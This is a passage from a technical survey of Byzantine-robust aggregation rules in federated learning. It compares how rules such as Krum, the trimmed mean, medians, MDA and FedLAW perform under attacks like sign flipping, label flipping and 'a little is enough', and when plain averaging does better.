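A study that used only sign flipping would have ranked Krum second of these four rules and the trimmed mean last. Under the "little" attack, the trimmed mean was second and Krum did no better than guessing. This difference between attacks is the strongest reason to be cautious about the rankings in the two papers by Cambus and colleagues.

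The results in the table also fit the theory poorly. With four Byzantine contributors among 17, the proven κ is 3.9 for the trimmed mean and 8.3 for either median, yet the geometric median's worst accuracy was twice the trimmed mean's. The two medians also had very different results despite having the same proven κ. One likely reason is that κ measures the length of the error and ignores its direction. Methods that work on each coordinate separately can discard values from the few contributors whose data include a rare digit, as in the earlier example of a word that 40 per cent of contributors use.

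Mixing raised the trimmed mean's worst accuracy from 27 to 79 per cent, the improvement mentioned earlier that the worst-case theorem cannot explain. Theory better explains why bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst accuracy from 58 to 40 per cent, since bucketing's guarantee depends on favourable shuffles. Bucketing gave identical results for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean because buckets of two turn 17 vectors into nine, and trimming four from each end leaves only the median.

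On CIFAR-10 with two Byzantine workers and moderately uneven data, the "little" attack kept the accuracy of bucketing with either median close to 10 per cent, again no better than guessing. Mixing was much more accurate. Label flipping was a far weaker attack, and every method plotted withstood it.

Accuracy also varied across the five seeds, typically by about seven percentage points for the four rules without mixing or bucketing and by 21 for the trimmed mean under label flipping. Cambus and colleagues report only one accuracy per setting, so the six-point gap between MDA and the box algorithm under extreme skew could easily be due to chance. Each digit accounts for about ten points of accuracy, and the result depends on which digits the Byzantine participant holds. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 57 per cent and complete failure.

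### Choosing the attack to fit the rule

González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) describe *ByzFL*, a software library for tests of this kind, and complain that most published experiments use custom code with different assumptions, attacks and measures, which makes fair comparison difficult. The same attack name can also refer to different attacks. In the papers by Cambus and colleagues, each sign-flipping liar reverses its own gradient, while in ByzFL every liar sends the same false vector, computed from all the honest vectors. The two versions are nearly the same on uniform data but can differ greatly when each contributor has data for only two digits.

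The library includes MDA, most of the other rules in these comparisons, and attacks that adapt to the rule they target. For "a little is enough" and the scaled negative mean, it tries a range of sizes in each round and uses the one that pushes the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. This matches the definition of a Byzantine contributor much more closely than a fixed sign flip does. It is still not the worst case, because the attack searches along only one line, and the largest error in one round may not do the most harm over many rounds.

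González and colleagues score a rule by its worst result over all the attacks tried. In their example, with ten honest contributors, two Byzantine ones and data that varied widely between contributors, the trimmed mean with clipping and mixing performed well under the adaptive "little" attack but poorly under the other two.

Their score, like the table above, uses the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training under each attack. This is a weakness because a rule that peaks at 80 per cent and then collapses scores the same as one that stays at 80. Such a table would partly hide MDA's instability under extreme skew. A server under attack also has no clean test set it can use to decide when to stop training.

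### Two hundred contributors

Ten or 17 contributors are few for federated learning. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) used 200, 10 to 40 per cent of them malicious. It tested five attacks, including reversed gradients, wrong labels and the "little" attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over five runs. Plain averaging was the undefended reference. MDA was again missing, unsurprisingly, since with 20 malicious contributors among 200 it would have about 10²⁷ groups to search.

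The proposed method, FedLAW, gives each contributor a weight and adjusts the weights during training. The server sends out a trial model, the contributors report their losses and gradients on it, and the server shifts weight towards those whose gradients help lower the overall loss. The server also sets a fixed number of weights to zero. Each update takes two exchanges instead of one. The analysis assumes that no false gradient is longer than the longest honest one.

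With 40 per cent malicious contributors on CIFAR-10, FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent accuracy under label flipping when contributors' data differed moderately. Bulyan, the best of the older rules, reached 62.2 per cent. Under reversed gradients, when contributors' data differed greatly, FedLAW reached 59.4 per cent and the next-best method 56.2 per cent. Versions of the geometric median and centred clipping diverged in the second test.

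These results are the opposite of what the breakdown points suggest. Bulyan did well with 80 Byzantine contributors out of 200, even though its guarantee requires at least 4f + 3 contributors to tolerate f Byzantine ones, and so covers at most 49. The geometric median has a guarantee for any number below 100 but failed. Neither result contradicts a theorem. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a particular attack will succeed, and a guarantee for 80 Byzantine contributors is not useful if the honest gradients vary so much that the permitted error is larger than the gradient itself.

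Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, found that centred clipping and the Huber rule broke down under large false vectors when data differed greatly between workers or many workers were Byzantine. Those rules only shorten distant vectors, whereas the rule Wang and colleagues propose excludes any vector beyond a threshold.

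An example with 19 points in a plane illustrates the difference. Ten honest points are scattered around (0, 0), and nine false ones lie near (10, 10). The Huber rule moved away from the honest mean even when it started there, while the new rule settled on it. The Huber rule's failure is expected, because the paper's own formula gives it a κ of about 1,370 for nine false points among 19. That allows an error of 37 honest standard deviations, and the false points were only about 14 units away. The example also favors the new rule, because a distant cluster is the easiest kind of attack for any rule that deletes vectors. A vector with its sign flipped is never that far out, so a test with sign flips alone would miss this difference between the rules.

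Apart from the ByzFL example, every accuracy comparison here comes from researchers who were proposing or defending one of the rules being compared. They had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the others. None of these tests goes beyond small images, so they provide little evidence about training large language models.

### Slowdowns

Accuracy per round does not show how long a round takes. In 2021, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured updates per second on ten machines for their two peer-to-peer protocols, repeated MDA and the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast. They set up both protocols to tolerate one Byzantine machine and compared their speed with that of machines that simply average each other's vectors.

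For ResNet image models, the largest with about 23 million parameters, repeated MDA was up to 1.7 times slower than plain averaging on identically distributed data. The reported slowdown on heterogeneous data was "almost the triple", which could mean about three or about five times. The trimmed mean was more than ten times slower, and heterogeneous data doubled its slowdown. Reliable broadcast accounts for most of the difference, since it needs many more messages. Small models slowed down more than large ones because plain averaging leaves much of the network's capacity unused when the vectors are short, whereas the robust protocols use it for extra exchanges.

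A separate run used seven machines, the smallest number for which MDA's guarantee covers one Byzantine machine. Both protocols followed nearly the same learning curve as plain averaging when measured by passes over the data.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call their evaluation "by no means exhaustive" and their code unoptimised, so the exact slowdown factors are dated. Two features of the design will still matter on newer hardware. For heterogeneous data, the protocol repeats the gradient exchange more often as training goes on, in proportion to log t, so a measurement taken early in training underestimates the slowdown over a long run. And with one Byzantine machine among ten, each machine has only nine groups to compare in MDA. The measurements therefore include communication time but almost none of the search time that makes MDA impractical with many Byzantine machines.

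## When the plain mean does better

A server applies its robust rule in every round, even when no worker sends false values. The server also has to assume a type of attack and a number of attackers, and both assumptions can be wrong. In some of these cases, the plain mean or a less conservative rule produces a better model.

### The price when nobody attacks

Suppose a server uses a rule built to withstand f̂ liars, but all n contributors are honest. The right answer is then the plain mean of the n vectors. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the worst-case error of a robust rule in this situation grows with f̂. According to the summary of their results in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, no such rule can guarantee a squared error below

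f̂/(n − f̂)

times the variance of the vectors. For ten contributors, this is only 0.11 if the server prepares for one liar, compared with the 0.67 given earlier for four.

The trimmed mean meets the limit exactly. Its output in each coordinate lies between the average of the n − f̂ smallest values and the average of the n − f̂ largest. Each of these averages leaves out f̂ of the n values, so it differs from the mean of all n by at most √(f̂/(n − f̂)) standard deviations.

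The last step also applies to any robust rule that averages n − f̂ of the received vectors. MDA, the smallest-variance rule, and Multi-Krum with its usual setting therefore have the same worst case when no worker is Byzantine, however much they differ under attack.

The medians can be farther from the mean, and the server can't reduce this distance by preparing for fewer faulty workers, because neither median depends on f̂. The geometric median's distance from the mean is at most the vectors' average distance from the geometric median. This average is no more than their average distance from the mean, which is at most one standard deviation, so the coefficient is at most 1. The coordinate-wise median is a trimmed mean with the maximum trimming, so its coefficient is just below 1 when n is large.

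Krum also wastes data when all contributors draw from the same distribution. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) estimates that Krum can need up to n times as many steps as averaging all n vectors, because it uses only one vector per round. Averaging 80 of 100 vectors would ideally take 1.25 times as many steps as averaging all 100.

More rounds of training do not remove the error caused by differences in data. Suppose there are ten contributors, all honest, and eight have the loss ½θ² while two have ½(θ − 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.2. A rule designed to tolerate two Byzantine contributors must return the gradient that the eight share, so training converges to θ = 0.

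*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients* reports how trimming affects accuracy when none of the contributors is Byzantine, using 16 contributors and a ResNet-20 model on CIFAR-10. When the contributors' data were very uneven, the plain mean reached 65.6 per cent accuracy. Trimming one value from each end lowered this to 62.3 per cent, trimming four to 48.5 and trimming seven to 43.4. When the contributors' data were similar, trimming seven from each end lowered accuracy only from 80.2 to 77.9 per cent.

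According to Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), Yang and colleagues suggest using a robust rule for most of training, then switching to plain averaging near the end if the machines are healthy. In the example above, one step with the plain mean and a learning rate of 1 would move the model from 0 to 0.2. This strategy is sensible protection against hardware faults but risky against an attacker, who can behave honestly until the switch.

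### When attackers can only change labels

*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) studies an attacker who can change only the labels of some contributors' training data. Its example is a spam filter that learns from its users. Some users may mark spam as harmless, but their software still computes and sends the gradients correctly.

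A wrong label can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In softmax regression, a standard method for sorting images into classes, the model assigns each class a probability. The gradient for one image is the image vector multiplied by the errors in these probabilities. Changing the label changes the list of errors by a vector of length √2, so the gradient moves by √2 times the length of the image vector.

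Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest mean. If f of the n contributors are poisoned, the plain mean differs from the honest mean by f/n times the average difference between the poisoned gradients and the honest mean, so its error is at most fA/n. If poisoned gradients can take any value, A has no limit and the bound is useless.

A robust rule's error depends on the honest gradients instead. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean. The error is then at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and cannot be below f/(n − 2f) when fewer than a third of the contributors are poisoned. Peng and colleagues prove that, with a learning rate of 1/L, the squared honest gradient after T rounds is at most 8L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T plus

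- plain mean: 10(f/n)²A²;
- robust rule: 10ρ²ξ².

With one poisoned contributor in ten, the plain mean has a better guarantee than any robust rule if A is below 1.25ξ. This condition fails when contributors have similar data, because ξ is then small. But when each contributor has data from a single class, honest gradients are about as far from their mean as poisoned ones are, and Peng and colleagues measured similar values of A and ξ.

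The plain mean also beat the robust rules in the seven-number example when the lies were moderate. However, the theorems compare only upper bounds. The constant ρ has to cover lies of any size, so a robust rule may do better than its guarantee when the lies are small.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one poisoned contributor among ten. It replaced each label b with either 9 − b or the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. They compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping and two other filters, including LFighter, which clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser clusters.

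With moderately uneven data, the filters generally did at least as well as the mean. When each contributor had data from only one class, the mean was the most accurate in every test, and the trimmed mean failed on both neural networks.

The theory does not explain that failure, because with one poisoned contributor in ten, the published error orders for the trimmed mean and the plain mean differ by a factor of only 1.56. A better explanation is in the last layer of these models, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of non-negative inputs. Training on an image raises the weights for its own label and lowers those for all other labels. For at least eight of the ten labels, only one contributor has images with that label. That contributor's value is always at one end of the list, so the trimmed mean deletes it and the weights for that label can never rise.

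No rule could have learned the poisoned contributor's own class either, because no other contributor had images of it. This probably explains part of the remaining gap between every method and training without an attack.

A further test varied how uneven the data was and what share of labels the poisoned contributor flipped. With the most uneven data, the mean did better than the robust methods at every flipping rate, including zero. So part of its advantage comes from robust methods doing worse even when nobody attacks. With somewhat less uneven data, the mean did better at flipping rates up to 70 per cent but did worse when the contributor flipped every label.

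In a longer version under nearly the same title, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to noisy gradients with momentum. They also proved that no algorithm that ignores contributors' identities can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of

(f/n)² · min(A², ξ²).

The plain mean matches this when A is at most of the same order as ξ. The longer version also reports that the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression when all contributors had similar data.

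These results seem to conflict with the work of Farhadkhani and colleagues, who proved that robust rules are optimal against data poisoning. But they allow poisoned data to change a gradient without limit, which can happen even if the attacker controls only labels. In ordinary regression, where labels are numbers, a label of a million produces a huge gradient. Whether the mean does better therefore depends on the loss as well as the attacker.

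*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean* (2026) extends the comparison to training without a server, where the shape of the network affects the error of robust rules but not that of a weighted mean. The mean can have lower error when data are uneven enough and the share of poisoned machines is smaller in the whole network than in some neighbourhoods. For example, a machine may have two poisoned neighbours out of five in a network where only 2 per cent of machines are poisoned. Repeated averaging dilutes their influence across the network, whereas a robust rule at that machine has to handle a poisoned share of 40 per cent. The dilution requires poisoned machines to average correctly too. The sign-flipping machines in the previous section did not, which is why repeated averaging helped their attack.

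### Guessing the number of liars

Most robust rules need an estimate f̂ of the number of Byzantine clients. If the estimate is too low, a trimmed mean has no finite κ, as we saw earlier. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients* adds that training can then diverge even if all honest clients share the same simple loss, because at least one false value survives in every round and the Byzantine clients can keep increasing it.

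Recall that if f̂ is at least f, the smallest possible coefficient is

κ = f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The paper proves that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing stays within a factor of 84 of this limit. The smallest-variance rule comes much closer. It averages n − f̂ vectors, and their variance is at most that of the n − f honest ones. The two groups share at least n − f − f̂ vectors. Reducing the honest group to the shared part removes at most f̂ vectors, and reducing the chosen group removes at most f. The earlier argument about leaving out vectors then gives

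κ ≤ (√f + √f̂)²/(n − f − f̂),

which is at most four times the limit, and equals it when nobody lies.

Suppose two of ten contributors are liars. Four honest contributors have the loss ½θ², the other four have ½(θ − 1)², and the liars pretend to have ½θ². The best model is θ = 0.5. If the server prepares for four liars, it must return the gradient that six contributors share, so training ends at θ = 0 and half of the honest contributors have no influence. The squared honest gradient there is 0.25, equal to the honest variance, which matches the smallest possible κ of 1 for this case. A trimmed mean that correctly prepares for two liars would average four 0s and two 1s, so training would end at θ = 0.33.

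The CIFAR-10 experiment also included runs in which four of the 16 contributors sent random noise. The table gives the trimmed mean's accuracy.

| Liars prepared for | Lower bound on κ | Accuracy, very uneven data | Accuracy, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | infinite | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 3 | infinite | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 49.8% | 75.8% |
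| 7 | 1.40 | 43.7% | 74.0% |

When the workers' data was very uneven, underestimating the number of Byzantine workers by one lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, while overestimating it by one lowered accuracy by about five. When the data was similar across workers, even overestimating by three lowered accuracy by less than two points. A server that is unsure of the number should therefore guess high, but a large overestimate lowers accuracy considerably when the data is uneven.

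The low result for trimming three values from each end is surprising, because noise is a crude attack. In each coordinate, all four false values fall at the same end with probability one in eight, and trimming then leaves one of them in the mean.

On very uneven data, trimming set to tolerate four Byzantine workers also gave better accuracy when four were present (54.6 per cent) than when there were none (48.5 per cent). This is probably because the noise they sent was among the extreme values that trimming removes. Trimming then removed about four of the 12 honest values in each coordinate, compared with eight of 16 when all workers were honest. Byzantine workers that sent values near the middle would not reduce the number of honest values removed in this way.

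### Honest minorities and adaptive attackers

The definition of robustness implies that honest contributors with unusual data can lose their influence. If n − f̂ contributors send nearly the same vector, a rule with a finite κ must return something close to it, whatever the other f̂ send, even if they are honest. For example, if ten hospitals train a model and two of them treat a rare disease, those two could lose nearly all influence on it. Average accuracy can hide this, because a class that makes up 1 per cent of the test images affects the score by at most one percentage point. To detect the problem, an operator would have to know which groups exist and measure accuracy on each group's data separately.

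Advocates of robust rules can reply that an attacker chooses the attack after learning about the defence, so the worst case is the right standard. If so, finding that known attacks do little harm is weak evidence of safety. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) supports this concern with a new attack, Trapsetter, that lowered test accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than the best earlier attacks. The paper warns against regarding existing defences as secure. But it also aims for good performance on average as well as in the worst case, by choosing among several defences during training.

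The strength of the reply depends on who computes the gradients. If users' devices compute them, an attacker who can change labels can probably also change the program and send any vector, and one such device is enough to control the plain mean. If the operator runs all the machines and outsiders only supply labels, the limit on A comes from the operator's software, and the case for the mean is much stronger.

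A server can also enforce a limit by shortening every vector longer than ξ to length ξ. At the best model the honest gradients average zero, so none is longer than ξ and the server leaves them unchanged. The faulty contributors can then move the mean by at most fξ/n, even if they are fully Byzantine. As with centred clipping, the server has to know ξ, and a cap that is too low shortens the gradients of honest contributors whose data are unusual.
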